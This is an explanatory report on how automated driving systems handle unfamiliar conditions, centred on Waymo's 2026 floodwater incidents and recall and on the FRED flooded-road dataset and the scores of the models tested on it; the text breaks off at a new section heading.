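# Self-driving cars in unfamiliar conditions: flooded roads, other failures, and how the gaps are tested

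## How a driverless car learns to drive, and what counts as unfamiliar

A driverless car is one in which hardware and software do all the driving and nobody on board has to watch the road. Engineers call this hardware and software an automated driving system, shortened to "ADS" in official US filings and to "the driving system" in this report. Most of the field takes its vocabulary from SAE International's *J3016* (2021), which sorts driving automation into levels. At Levels 1 and 2, the software helps a human driver, who must keep supervising it. At Level 4, which includes today's robotaxis, the system drives by itself within set limits and must bring the car to a safe stop without help when it cannot go on.

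This report mentions Waymo and Tesla most often. Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. By August 2026, Waymo reported that its cars had driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver (*10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, 2026). Tesla opened a robotaxi service in June 2025. It also sells cars with driver assistance, which requires the driver to stay fully engaged, according to its annual report to investors (*Form 10-K*, 2025).

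Driving systems learn much of their skill from recorded driving, most of which is uneventful. They have trouble with the long tail, the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common. Floodwater is one of these. In April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio detected a flooded stretch of road, slowed down and kept going.

### From sensors to steering

Waymo's cars carry cameras, lidar and radar. Cameras detect colour and text, so they can tell a red light from a green one and read signs. Lidar measures the three-dimensional shape of the surroundings precisely by bouncing laser light off them and timing its return. Radar measures how fast things move and keeps working in heavy rain, fog or dust. Tesla uses cameras but no lidar or radar. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, argues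 that better AI cannot make up for missing sensors, because a network can do little about something absent from its input. He has a commercial interest in that view, though the narrower point about missing input is hard to dispute.

Perception turns the raw sensor measurements into a description of the scene, including cyclists, lane edges and the color of traffic lights. Prediction estimates what other road users will do over the next few seconds. Planning then picks a trajectory, which is a path with a speed at each point, and control software converts it into steering, braking and acceleration.

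Many systems also carry a detailed map, with lanes and signs already marked. Waymo treats its map as a "prior", a starting assumption that the live sensors can correct. The map is most useful in poor visibility, and it lets the onboard computer use more of its processing power on whatever has changed, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign. But the map describes the road as it was at the last update, so if a lane is under water, the sensors have to detect it or staff have to edit the map.

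### Modular and end-to-end designs

In a modular design, engineers build perception, prediction and planning as separate programs and specify what each passes to the next. The perception program might output a cyclist's distance as 12 metres and speed as 4 metres per second, and the planner works from those values without receiving the image. Engineers can test each program separately and, after a mistake, check which one produced the wrong output. However, any information that has no field in the output is lost. If there is no field for water depth, for example, the planner cannot take depth into account.

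An end-to-end system turns sensor data into a driving plan with one trained network, or with a chain of networks trained together. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, explained why the company chose this approach in a conference talk, *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025). Elluswamy said Tesla had used a modular system because it was easier to debug, but found that information was lost between perception and planning, and that human preferences were very hard to code. His example was a large puddle on a two-way road. A driver who can see that nothing is coming will move into the oncoming lane to avoid it. To program that choice, engineers have to assign numbers to the unpleasantness of the puddle and the danger of the oncoming lane, and those numbers change with every scene.

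The same freedom creates a difficulty that Elluswamy described in a later talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026). He roughly estimates that 30 seconds of video from all the cameras, plus the other inputs, comes to about two billion tokens (small units of data), which the network has to reduce to two: the next steering command and the next acceleration. With so much input, many accidental patterns will fit the recordings. If tree branches happened to shake when drivers braked, a network could learn to brake for shaking branches. A feature that matches the intended rule in the training data but not elsewhere is called a proxy. Tesla's engineers look for such errors by having the network also output detected vehicles, road edges or an explanation in words. These outputs help with debugging, but a correct explanation does not prove that the explanation caused the action.

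Waymo places its system between the two designs. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model with three main parts. A sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions. A vision-language model, a network trained on images and text together, handles scenes that need broader knowledge. A "world decoder" uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and generate trajectories. The parts exchange embeddings, which are lists of numbers whose meaning emerges in training, as well as readable items such as objects and lanes. A separate onboard layer then checks each proposed trajectory and, according to Waymo, can block one that risks a collision or breaks a traffic law. Thirumalai told Axios that pure end-to-end systems did not meet the company's safety bar at the scale it operates. Axios pointed out that such a bar favours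 the company with the longest record, and that the debate remains open.

The debate over "end-to-end" systems may also be smaller than the marketing suggests. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov, who explains that the term refers to how a system is trained, not how many parts it has. During training, an error in Waymo's final plan leads to corrections in all three parts of its system, much as it would throughout a single network. By the companies' own accounts, they seem to differ in that Waymo keeps a readable description of the scene and an independent check on the plan. Outsiders cannot inspect either system, so they cannot tell how much these features help on an unusual road.

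### Learning from examples and from trial and error

Imitation learning starts from recordings of people driving. Each recorded moment pairs what the sensors captured with what the driver did next. The network outputs an action, and the training program measures how far it is from the driver's action and adjusts the network's internal weights to reduce the difference. This is repeated across an enormous number of examples. If the drivers in the recordings steered around puddles, the network will tend to do so too, without anyone writing a rule about puddles. But careful drivers rarely drift towards the kerb, so the recordings contain little about how to recover from a drift, and a small error can carry the car into positions for which the network has almost no examples. Elluswamy also warned that a model trained this way can score very well against fixed recordings and still drive poorly,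 because its actions don't affect what happens in a recording.

Reinforcement learning replaces the driver's example with a score. The network drives in a simulator, receives rewards for good driving and penalties for bad, and training shifts it towards whatever raises the expected total. Waymo uses a second model, the Critic, to evaluate the driving. Tesla has trained a network that generates the next camera images from the previous ones and the car's latest action, so that its driving software can practise in generated video. This practice can teach recoveries that no human ever recorded, but only for situations that the simulator renders properly and the reward system scores correctly. For example, if simulated floodwater behaves like a dark patch of tarmac, the car receives no penalty for driving into it.

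Both companies work hard to find rare training data. Tesla sets triggers in customers' cars that save unusual moments, since a random sample would be mostly uneventful highway driving. Waymo once depended heavily on recordings of human drivers and now has far more miles from its own driverless cars. To handle rare situations, Waymo also uses a vision-language model, which draws on knowledge from outside driving. In Waymo's example, the lane beside a burning vehicle may be physically clear, but the sensible move is to turn around or take another route. The model provides only hints like this, because Waymo finds such models too slow for real-time control and weak at judging space.

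### Operating limits, safe stops and remote help

Each Level 4 system is meant to work only within its operational design domain, a set of roads, weather conditions, speeds and times. The company normally sets these limits, but a regulator can tighten them. California's new rules let the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) restrict the size of a company's fleet and where, how fast and in what weather it drives when public safety requires it, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

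When a car leaves its operating limits or something in it breaks, a Level 4 system must be able to reach a minimal risk condition. SAE International defines this as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. The car can pull onto the shoulder, but stopping in its current lane can also qualify. This requirement leaves a gap in unfamiliar conditions, because nothing triggers the manoeuvre if the system has no broken part and does not detect that it has left its limits.

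The car can also request help from people. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes remote assistance staff who respond to specific requests from the car with advice that the system may reject. About 70 of them were on duty at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. They do not watch the cars continuously, so their help mostly depends on the car sending a request. Practice differs between companies. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey questioned seven of them for *Remote Back Seat Operators* and found that Tesla's remote staff can drive a car themselves at up to 10 miles per hour. All seven refused to disclose how often staff step in, so outsiders don't know how many unfamiliar situations the software handles alone.

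### What "unfamiliar" means

The formal term for an unfamiliar input is out of distribution. Suppose the training inputs come from a probability distribution *P*, which covers the places, seasons and traffic in the recordings. Engineers test the network on further recordings from *P* and find that it gets a small share *ε* of them wrong. That error rate holds for *P*, but on the road the inputs come from another distribution, *Q*. An input is out of distribution if *Q* produces it but *P* almost never does.

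A little arithmetic shows how much a good average can hide. Let *A* be the set of flooded-road scenes and *P(A)* their share of the training distribution. Errors on *A* cannot add up to more than the total, so

error rate on *A* ≤ *ε* / *P(A)*.

If the overall error rate is one in a thousand and flooded scenes make up one input in a million, the right-hand side is 1,000. No error rate can exceed 1, so the bound rules out nothing. The network could get every flooded scene wrong and still have an overall error rate of one in a thousand. If a storm then makes flooded scenes one input in fifty, such a network fails on at least 2% of its inputs.

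Networks often generalise beyond *P*. Elluswamy said that Tesla's first software for China drove there after training on "literally zero China data", and he supported this with video clips of narrow mountain roads and crossing sheep. Selected clips show that such generalisation happens but not how often it fails, and low error is guaranteed only under *P*.

Unfamiliar situations also differ in what exactly is new:

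- A known thing can have a new appearance, like a stop sign plastered with snow.
- The thing itself can be of a new kind, such as a sinkhole, if the recordings contained none.
- A familiar thing can call for an unusual response. A police officer and a red light are both ordinary sights, but an officer who waves traffic through the red light reverses what the light normally requires.

More recordings of snowy signs should help a system recognize those signs, but they won't help it respond to the officer. In that situation, it can identify every object correctly and still do the wrong thing.

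### Where a failure can lie

When a car handles such a situation badly, the fault can lie in four places:

- Sensing: the hazard leaves no usable trace in the sensor data.
- Recognition: the trace is there, but the system takes the hazard for something else or for nothing.
- Response: the system recognises the hazard and chooses the wrong action.
- Operating limits: the car should not have been on that road in those conditions at all.

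These can overlap, and in an end-to-end network without an explicit perception step, even the engineers have trouble telling recognition from response.

Outsiders learn where a fault lies mainly from recall filings. A US safety recall is a manufacturer's formal notice to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, that a product has a safety defect. The manufacturer must also supply a remedy, which for a driving system is usually a software or map change. The company usually owns the cars and updates them remotely, so no customer has to visit a workshop. After the San Antonio flood, Waymo applied an interim remedy to every affected car the same day, as it reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

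Recall filings are short and do not always identify a single fault. In July 2026 Waymo recalled its driving system because cars could enter freeway construction zones at speed. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributed this to the system wrongly prioritising the avoidance of other hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the zone. The first is a fault of response and the second a fault of recognition, and it is unclear from the wording which of them, or whether both, affected any particular car.

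## Waymo's cars on flooded roads in 2026

Waymo recalled its driving system over flooded roads two months before recalling the same system over freeway construction zones. The earlier filing is more definite about the fault. On faster roads, the cars could detect water that might be too deep, slow down and still drive into it.

During a storm in September 2025, Waymo cars with passengers aboard got stuck in floodwater in Phoenix, according to Government Technology's *Waymo San Antonio Service Pause May Be Its Longest to Date*. Nobody was hurt, and Waymo paused service there for three days. Landymore's *Days After Mass Bricking Event, Waymo Fleet Shuts Down Again* reports that Waymo suspended rides in the San Francisco Bay Area in December 2025 because of a flash flood warning from the National Weather Service. Waymo therefore already had some practice in keeping its cars off the road when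 forecasters expected a flood, but the trouble in 2026 came mostly from water the cars met while already driving.

### Two cars in San Antonio

Waymo opened its San Antonio service in February 2026, with a few dozen cars in a 60-square-mile area. In early April, one of them got stuck in floodwater near McCullough Avenue and Contour Drive. The car was empty, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo set to return to San Antonio after flood incidents paused service* (2026). The chronology in Waymo's later recall report starts with the next incident, so the report doesn't include this car's speed or whether it detected the water.

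On Monday 20 April, 4.42 inches of rain fell at San Antonio's airport, according to KSAT's *Waymo temporarily pauses San Antonio operations after vehicle entered flooded road* (2026). Another empty car slowed at a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit but kept going, and the current swept it into Salado Creek. Recovering the car took most of that Friday. Waymo stopped carrying passengers anywhere in the city.

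Waymo said in its recall report that the car had detected the flood and driven on. The company's first statements were vaguer. It told KSAT that the car had entered a flooded road during intense rain and that flowing water had pulled it in. A spokesman told the San Antonio Express-News that the car was "caught in the rising waters", which could easily have suggested that it had no chance to avoid them.

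### What the recall report establishes

The recall, number 26E026, covers 3,791 units of Waymo's fifth- and sixth-generation driving system, and Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect. Several dates circulate for it, because the process had several steps:

- 20 April: the car enters the water, and Waymo restricts where and when its fleet may drive.
- 24 April: Waymo's Safety Board decides to conduct a recall.
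- 1 May: NHTSA's date for Waymo's report. Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars after some failed to avoid* (2026) gives 30 April as the filing date.
- 6 May: the submission date on the published version of the report.
- 11 May: NHTSA acknowledges the recall in a letter and requires an amended report, because Waymo has not yet supplied a final remedy.

The word "recall" misled some outlets. AccuWeather (2026) wrote that Waymo was recalling 3,800 robotaxis "from roads in six major cities". CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026) said the company pulled all 3,791 cars after a later flood in Atlanta. Waymo did not take the fleet off the road. It had applied a temporary correction to every car on 20 April, before it decided on a recall. Outside San Antonio, passengers could expect little change except in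 severe weather, according to a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Waymo recalls robotaxis for flood fixes*.

In the defect report that NHTSA published, Waymo wrote that on higher-speed roads a car "may slow but not stop in response to detecting a potentially untraversable flooded lane". An untraversable lane is one that a car cannot safely drive through. In its letter *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA wrote that the software may let a car slow and then drive into standing water. The Los Angeles Times quoted this summary, which doesn't mention detection, so anyone who read only the coverage could have concluded that the cars failed to notice the water.

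By Waymo's account, recognition worked at least in part and the response failed. The word "potentially" leaves some doubt about recognition, because a system can detect water in a lane and still badly underestimate its depth. If that happened in San Antonio, driving on slowly may have been a sensible response to the estimated depth, and recognition would be partly at fault.

The form's field for the cause of the defect is blank in the published version. The fault could have been in a trained network that estimated the depth or proposed the path, or in something engineers wrote by hand, such as the penalty assigned to stopping on a fast road or a final safety check that had no rule about water. The filing is consistent with all of these, so it doesn't prove that machine learning failed in San Antonio.

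Waymo gave production dates from March 2022 to April 2026 for the affected systems. The fault may therefore have existed for years before it caused a car to end up in a creek. This is plausible because the fault matters only when a car encounters deep water on a high-speed road.

### The interim remedy

The correction of 20 April changed the operating limits but, as far as the filing describes, not how a car responds to water. Waymo used weather-related controls to restrict driving when floods were more likely and changed the maps to keep cars away from places where a fast road might flood. It has not published the rainfall levels or the list of roads.

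Waymo was already setting operating limits based on research into how its driving system performed in rain, snow and fog (Waymo, 2022). The company also told AccuWeather that it monitors forecasts, official alerts and live conditions and adjusts its operations to them (*Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents*, 2026).

Restrictions can be introduced faster than a change to the driving software, which needs development and testing. But they only reduce how often a car meets a flood, and a car that still meets one has the same software as before. Restrictions therefore depend on being triggered before the water arrives, or on a map that already excludes the road.

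### Atlanta, 20 May

A heavy afternoon downpour and storm drains clogged with debris flooded streets across Atlanta, submerged several ordinary cars and closed the northbound lanes of a major freeway, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*. An empty Waymo car encountered a flooded road, stopped in the water and got stuck. Waymo said this happened before the National Weather Service issued any flash flood warning, watch or advisory, and before the company's internal triggers took effect.

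Waymo told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that official alerts are only one input to its weather monitoring, but the other inputs evidently came too late as well. Clogged drains also weaken the map-based half of the remedy, because water can then collect on roads with no history of flooding. The newspaper asked how a car would respond to a flood that weather didn't cause, such as one from a burst water main, and Waymo did not answer. Weather forecasts don't cover such floods, so the outcome depends on what the car itself detects and does.

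One of the newspaper's videographers, Rachael Knudsen, was riding in another Waymo that day. Her usual 20-minute commute took two and a half hours, and the car got stuck three times:

- It tried to pull over for safety and ended up in a flooded church car park. A customer service agent had to reverse it out.
- About 15 minutes later it drove into a flooded road at normal speed, jerked and stopped. After five to ten minutes it got out by itself.
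- Under a bridge it took the right-hand lane, which held more water, while cars in the left lane were getting through. An agent had to reverse it again.

This is one passenger's account, but it differs from the recall report, in which the defect is that a car slows but fails to stop. On the second occasion, Knudsen's car apparently did not slow at all, which suggests that it either failed to detect the water or classified it as shallow. In the car park, the attempt at a safe stop led the car into more water, which is a separate worry.

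Her description of the agents also seems to conflict with Waymo's position that remote staff give advice that the car may reject. Both could be true, because a passenger can't tell whether an agent is steering or has suggested a path that the software follows.

The Atlanta incident exposed the limits of weather triggers and map exclusions, but it did not test Waymo's finished software. The measures described in the recall report were restrictions, in force since 20 April, and the final remedy was still in development. Some coverage nevertheless treated the incident as the failure of a software fix. For example, electrive's *Waymo Robotaxis face challenges on motorways and during flooding* (2026) described a software update the week before that had tried to address flooded streets.

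Waymo paused service in Atlanta and several other cities. Outlets disagree on how many:

| Outlet | Count | Cities |
|---|---|---|
| electrive | 4 | Atlanta, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio |
| CBS News | 5 | the same four and Austin |
| AccuWeather | 6 | the same five and Nashville |

The count of five comes from CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*, written in November. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) gives six, as does AccuWeather. Six cities were probably without service at some point in late May, though not necessarily all at once, since AccuWeather noted that service had already resumed in some. In San Antonio, Waymo's cars were driving themselves again by 12 May, but without passengers.

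The company also took its cars off freeways in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami. It gave construction zones and flooded roads as reasons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety* (2026).

### When to stop and when to drive on

A car that stopped at every puddle would be useless in the rain. How cautious it should be depends on the chance that the water is too deep and on how bad each possible mistake would be. A simple calculation illustrates this trade-off, though Waymo has not published the method its cars use.

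Let *p* be the chance, given everything the sensors have picked up, that the lane is untraversable. Let C_enter be the cost of driving into an untraversable lane, and C_stop the cost of stopping for a lane that was fine. Correct choices cost nothing. On average, driving on then costs *p* × C_enter, and stopping costs (1 − *p*) × C_stop. Stopping is the cheaper choice when

(1 − *p*) × C_stop < *p* × C_enter,

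which rearranges to

*p* > C_stop / (C_stop + C_enter).

If entering deep water is 200 times as bad as stopping needlessly, the car should stop whenever the chance of deep water is above 1/201, or about 0.5%. It should therefore stop even when the chance of getting through is 99%. If entering deep water is only 20 times as bad, the threshold rises to 1/21, or about 4.8%.

Caution also leads to unnecessary stops. If a car stops at many lanes where *p* is exactly 0.5%, only one stop in 200 will have been necessary. The other 199 will look pointless to the drivers behind.

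Something like this happened in Austin in early May, when a Waymo stalled at water on North Lamar Boulevard while human drivers in the next lane passed easily, according to Traffic Technology Today. The comparison is a little unfair, since the next lane may have been shallower. But seeing other cars get through is useful evidence about depth and should lower *p*, though by less if the car was a tall pickup.

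Road speed affects every part of the calculation. Braking hard on a fast road risks a rear-end collision, so C_stop, the harm from a needless stop, goes up. Suppose C_stop is ten times as high on a 40 mph road as on a quiet street, while the harm from entering the water stays the same. Entering the water is then 20 times as harmful as a needless stop, down from 200, and the threshold for stopping rises from 0.5% to 4.8%. A car that estimates *p* at 2% would stop on the quiet street but keep driving on the faster road.

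That would produce the pattern in the recall report, where cars detect the water but fail to stop, particularly on higher-speed roads. This is only one possible explanation, and the filing does not confirm it. It also leaves out that entering water at speed is more dangerous, because the tyres can lose their grip on the road. If C_enter rises as much as C_stop, the threshold does not move.

Higher speed also leaves less time. If a car brakes at 4 metres per second squared on a wet road, after a delay of half a second, it needs about 21 metres to stop from 25 mph, 49 metres from 40 mph and 120 metres from 65 mph. On a fast road the system has to judge the water from much further away, where its estimate of *p* will usually be worse.

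Slowing down first is therefore a good idea, as long as the system then reassesses whether to continue. Once the car has slowed, its sensors have a closer view of the water, and coming to a full stop adds less risk than braking hard from 40 mph. Both are reasons to stop if it is still unclear whether the road is safe. Slowing down and then driving in anyway achieves little, because deep water is still dangerous at 10 mph.

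### How human drivers compare

People also drive into floodwater, and it often kills them. Floods kill roughly a hundred people in the United States in a typical year. The National Weather Service, citing the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, warns that more than half of flood drownings happen when someone drives into dangerous water. It also warns that a foot of rushing water can carry away most cars, and two feet can carry away SUVs and trucks.

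A foot of water may not look like much, but a rough calculation supports the warning. A car floats when it displaces its own weight in water. Treat the body as a watertight box with mass *m* and floor area *A*, and let the floor sit at height *c* above the road. The car then floats at a depth of

*d* = *c* + *m* / (*ρA*),

where *ρ* is the density of water, 1,000 kilograms per cubic metre. Take a small car of 1,200 kg with a floor area of 6.8 square metres, 15 cm above the road. It floats in about 33 cm of water, or 13 inches. An electric SUV of 2,200 kg with a floor area of 8.9 square metres and the same clearance floats in about 40 cm, or 16 inches. It weighs nearly twice as much, but its bigger floor displaces more water.

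Real cars leak and have wheel arches, so the true depths differ somewhat. A current can also move a car well before it floats. In 30 cm of water, that SUV's tyres carry only about 40% of its weight, so they have about 40% of their normal grip to resist the sideways push.

Nobody has died in Waymo's known flood incidents, but that is very weak evidence that its cars handle floods better than people do. Americans drive about three trillion miles a year. If around 50 people a year die after driving into floodwater, that is one death per 60 billion miles. At that rate, human drivers would be expected to cause about 0.003 such deaths over the roughly 200 million miles that Waymo's cars have driven.

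A fairer comparison would count how often each kind of driver meets a flooded road and what happens next. No such count exists for human drivers, because nobody records the ones who turn around. Waymo's error is more systematic than individual human misjudgments, because all 3,791 of its systems had the same defect. It is also easier to correct, because one good update can reach the whole fleet.

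### The return to San Antonio and the San Francisco storm

Waymo began carrying passengers in San Antonio again in September, about five months after the accident. According to CultureMap San Antonio, the company had changed its alerts to react quickly to heavy rain and updated the software to detect floodwater better and adjust the car's route. On 14 October it opened the service to everyone in the city, as KSAT's *Waymo launches fully autonomous ride-hailing service in San Antonio* (2026) reported.

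The faster alerts address the timing problem from Atlanta. The software update seems closer to a remedy for the April accident, particularly the ability to change route, because Waymo says the car had detected the water. But the company has not published test results or said how deep the water must be before a car stops or turns away. It is also unclear whether these updates are the final remedy for the recall, since no amended report describing that remedy appears to be public as of early December 2026.

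On 18 November, downtown San Francisco received 2.31 inches of rain, the most for that date since 1918 and not far below the city's average for all of November, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). This time Waymo had hours of warning. It followed the storm, reduced the number of cars on the road, and paused service across the Bay Area at around 11 a.m. At least five cars still got stuck on flooded streets, by Mayor Daniel Lurie's count.

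One Waymo car stopped at Oak Street and Cole Street in the lane with the least water, blocking the best route for other traffic. Another sat disabled in floodwater on Bayshore Boulevard. A passenger, Amy Gutiérrez, said her car stopped at the flooded crossing of Fell Street and Masonic Avenue. After half an hour of failed attempts, Waymo's staff remotely got it into the right-hand lane.

Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck on flooded* (2026) described the cars as "seemingly unable (or unwilling) to drive through water". Whether they were unable or unwilling matters for judging the September updates. If the software stopped a car because the water might be too deep, it did what the San Antonio car should have done, though perhaps too cautiously or too late to stop somewhere harmless. If the water stalled the car, the system had again driven into a flood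 it should have avoided. Videos of a stationary car rarely show which happened, and the reports do not establish whether the San Francisco cars were running the software from San Antonio.

The storm also showed that the simple calculation is incomplete, because it treats every needless stop as a separate event that does a fixed amount of harm. In a citywide flood, many cars may stop within the same hour, on streets that ambulances and fire engines need, and staff who could help one car may have many waiting.

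Service resumed the next day. Four days later, at 4 a.m. on Monday 23 November, Waymo paused Bay Area service again, this time before the bad weather arrived. The company cited forecasts of severe storms, exceptionally high tides and the city's advice to avoid unnecessary travel, according to WSB Radio's *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area ahead of stormy Thanksgiving* (2026). Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reported that Waymo planned to restore service gradually as the weather improved. Restrictions work best for a flood like this one, because tide tables and storm forecasts give days of notice, whereas the Atlanta downpour had flooded the streets before the first official alert.

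## Detecting standing water and the FRED dataset

Weather alerts and map exclusions keep many cars away from floods, but a car that meets water on an open road has to rely on its sensors, and water is difficult for all of them. A pool reflects the colours around it and often returns no laser light, and its depth is hard to judge from the surface.

### Why water is hard to sense

Light from a puddle reaches a camera by several routes. Nguyen, Milford and Mahony (2017), in *3D tracking of water hazards with polarized stereo cameras*, add up the light that bounces off the surface, the light that dirt in the water scatters, and the light that comes from the road underneath. The mix depends on the viewing angle. If the camera is 1.77 metres above the road, as on their test car, the standard equations for reflection give these shares for ordinary unpolarised light:

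- 5 metres away, the surface reflects about 14%.
- 20 metres away, it reflects about 58%.
- 50 metres away, it reflects about 80%.

A distant puddle mostly reflects the sky or trees behind it, and the road underneath is visible only at close range. Han and colleagues (2018) point out in *Single Image Water Hazard Detection Using FCN with Reflection Attention Units* that the same water looks different depending on the viewing angle, surroundings and weather. A network that has learned to detect water by looking for bright reflections of sky on the road may miss brown water under trees.

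Water absorbs most of a near-infrared lidar pulse or reflects it away from the receiver, according to *Scalable Surface Water Mapping up to Fine-scale using Geometric Features of Water* (2023). That paper covers lidar on aircraft, which points almost straight down. A car's lidar hits the water at a shallow angle, so a calm surface reflects even more of the pulse away from the car. Missing returns are a sign of water, but an ambiguous one, because a parked car also leaves a gap in the measurements behind it.

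Radar does not help much with depth either, because its waves barely penetrate water and so cannot measure the road below. Researchers have also tried ultrasonic sensors, microphones and short-range radar. In *AGSENet*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) review these earlier methods and note that they add cost and miss shallow water. A stored map can mark low-lying roads but can't show the current water level.

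### Depth and current

Since a car can't stop at every puddle, it needs to know how deep the water is and how fast it is moving. Depth matters even before a car floats, because water can get into an electric car's battery at depths of about 15 to 25 centimetres, according to *LLM-Powered Flood Depth Estimation from Social Media Imagery* (Fuad and Qian, 2026).

The sideways force of a current grows with the square of its speed. Take the 2,200 kg electric SUV from the earlier floating example, standing in 30 cm of water with about 40% of its weight still on its tyres. If the friction coefficient is 0.5, the tyres can resist a push of roughly 4,200 newtons. The current presses on about 0.7 square metres of the car's side. With a drag coefficient of 1, the force is

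*F* = ½ × 1,000 × 0.7 × *v*² = 350*v*² newtons.

At the same depth, the force is 350 newtons at 1 metre per second, less than a tenth of what the tyres can resist. At 3 metres per second it is 3,150 newtons, about three-quarters of that limit, and at 3.5 metres per second the car starts to slide.

A single image rarely shows how deep water is or how fast it is moving. A pool over a flat road and a pool over a deep dip can have the same outline and reflect the same sky. Depth can be judged only where something of known size, such as a kerb, a signpost or a tyre, stands in the water. Measuring the current takes at least two frames. Some researchers use several frames in a row, as in CSIRO's *Temporal 3D fully connected network for water-hazard detection*, but that network detects water and does not measure its speed.

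### The FRED recordings

Until recently, researchers had almost no public recordings of a sensor-equipped car approaching a flood. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) began publishing on water detection in the early 2000s but released no data. The best-known later collection, Puddle-1000, had 985 labelled images and went offline when its storage service closed. iMOVE's *Expanding Operating Design Domain of automated vehicles*, the description of an Australian research project, claims that nobody had studied how a vehicle's sensors detect flooded roads, which is too strong given JPL's work.

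The Australian project led to the Flooded Road Environments Dataset (*FRED*), which Malone, Demmel and Glaser published in May 2026. It contains about 5,340 samples from five sites near Brisbane. Mount Cotton has puddles, Pullenvale has a stream running across the road, and Cambogan, Dairy Creek and Holmview have serious flooding. A person drove the car as close to the water as was safe.

The car, a modified Renault Zoe, carried front and rear cameras, a 64-beam lidar on the roof and a satellite positioning system accurate to a few centimetres. The team later drove through four of the sites again, though not Mount Cotton, when they were dry, so that others can map the road surface and compare it with the flooded scene.

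For the flooded runs, the team labelled each pixel in the front camera's images as water hazard, road or other. Software carried labels from one frame to the next, and people checked and corrected them. The team did not label the lidar scans, because the water returned so few points. But each scan keeps an empty entry for every pulse that did not come back, so researchers can study the gaps.

The dataset amounts to about nine minutes of driving at roughly ten samples a second, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical. The labels mark where the water is but not how deep it is or how fast it moves.

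### How the tested models scored

Malone and colleagues measured detection with intersection over union (IoU), the usual score for models that assign a class to every pixel. If *P* is the set of pixels that the model marks as water and *G* the set that really shows water, then

IoU = |*P* ∩ *G*| / |*P* ∪ *G*|.

Suppose 1,000 pixels show water and the model marks 600 as water, 400 of them correctly. The overlap is 400 pixels and the two sets together cover 1,200, so the IoU is 33%, compared with 100% for a perfect match.

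The formula is undefined when an image contains no water and the model marks none, because both sets are empty. The team scored such images as 100%, which rewards a model for correctly marking no water on a dry road. But a model that never reported water would also score above zero on any test set with some dry frames.

The main test used DeepLab V3, an established network design, with an added component from Han and colleagues that directs the network towards reflections. The team trained it on the puddles at Mount Cotton and tested it at the other four sites. They also ran existing models built for related jobs. V-Flood detects urban flooding in video, GA-Nav classifies off-road terrain (in two versions, each trained on a different dataset), and the YOLOv8 model had learned from general images of water. The table shows the average IoU in per cent:

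| Site | DeepLab V3 | V-Flood | GA-Nav (RUGD) | GA-Nav (RELLIS) | YOLOv8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Cotton | 86.88 | 30.31 | 21.78 | 23.00 | 19.22 |
| Cambogan | 31.06 | 19.37 | 13.59 | 0.56 | 12.35 |
| Dairy Creek | 6.93 | 43.42 | 0.00 | 5.75 | 0.00 |
| Holmview | 18.82 | 19.77 | 17.00 | 2.75 | 25.00 |
| Pullenvale | 17.99 | 19.53 | 20.83 | 7.62 | 24.88 |

DeepLab V3 scored 86.88 on the same sequence it was trained on, so that score mostly shows that the network could fit those images. It averaged about 19 at the other sites. Zhang and colleagues reported that their new network beat earlier ones by 0.62 to 2.03 percentage points on three puddle datasets. Those gains look small compared with a drop of more than 55 points from one Brisbane site to another.

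The test was harsh, though, because one short sequence of puddles is very little training data, and the other models had never been trained on flooded roads seen from a car. No commercial driving system took part. Waymo has far more data and better sensors, and it says its car in San Antonio did detect the flood. FRED's results show that these research models don't transfer well to new sites, but they don't measure how well a robotaxi detects water.

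### Missed water, false alarms and lost positions

All the models had trouble detecting distant water. At Cambogan, DeepLab V3 marked the flood fairly well up close but missed most of it from a moderate distance.

Distant water is harder to detect partly because it fills less of the image. FRED's front camera has 1,200 rows of pixels and a vertical field of view of about 32 degrees. If the camera is 1.77 metres above a flat road, a pool 10 metres long fills about 186 rows when its near edge is 10 metres away. When the near edge is 71 metres away, the pool fills six or seven rows, and most of the light in them is reflected sky.

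The models also falsely detected water on dry road, often where there were shadows or the surface was uneven. A car that acted on these detections would brake unnecessarily. Lowering the detection threshold to catch more distant water would usually cause more false detections.

Flooding also made it harder for software to work out where the car was. In visual place recognition, a program compares the current image with a library of images from known positions and picks the closest match. Malone and colleagues tested eight such methods, counting a match as correct if it was within 10 metres of the true position. All eight matched every dry image correctly. On flooded images, average accuracy fell by about 5 to 8 percentage points for seven methods and by 18 for the eighth. At Cambogan, the worst method found the right place only 61% of the time.

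The perfect dry scores were easy to get because the test and library images came from the same day. The flooded images came from other days, so changes in light or vegetation may explain part of the drop in scores. At Pullenvale, where the water covered less of the scene, the scores barely dropped.

### How early a car must detect the water

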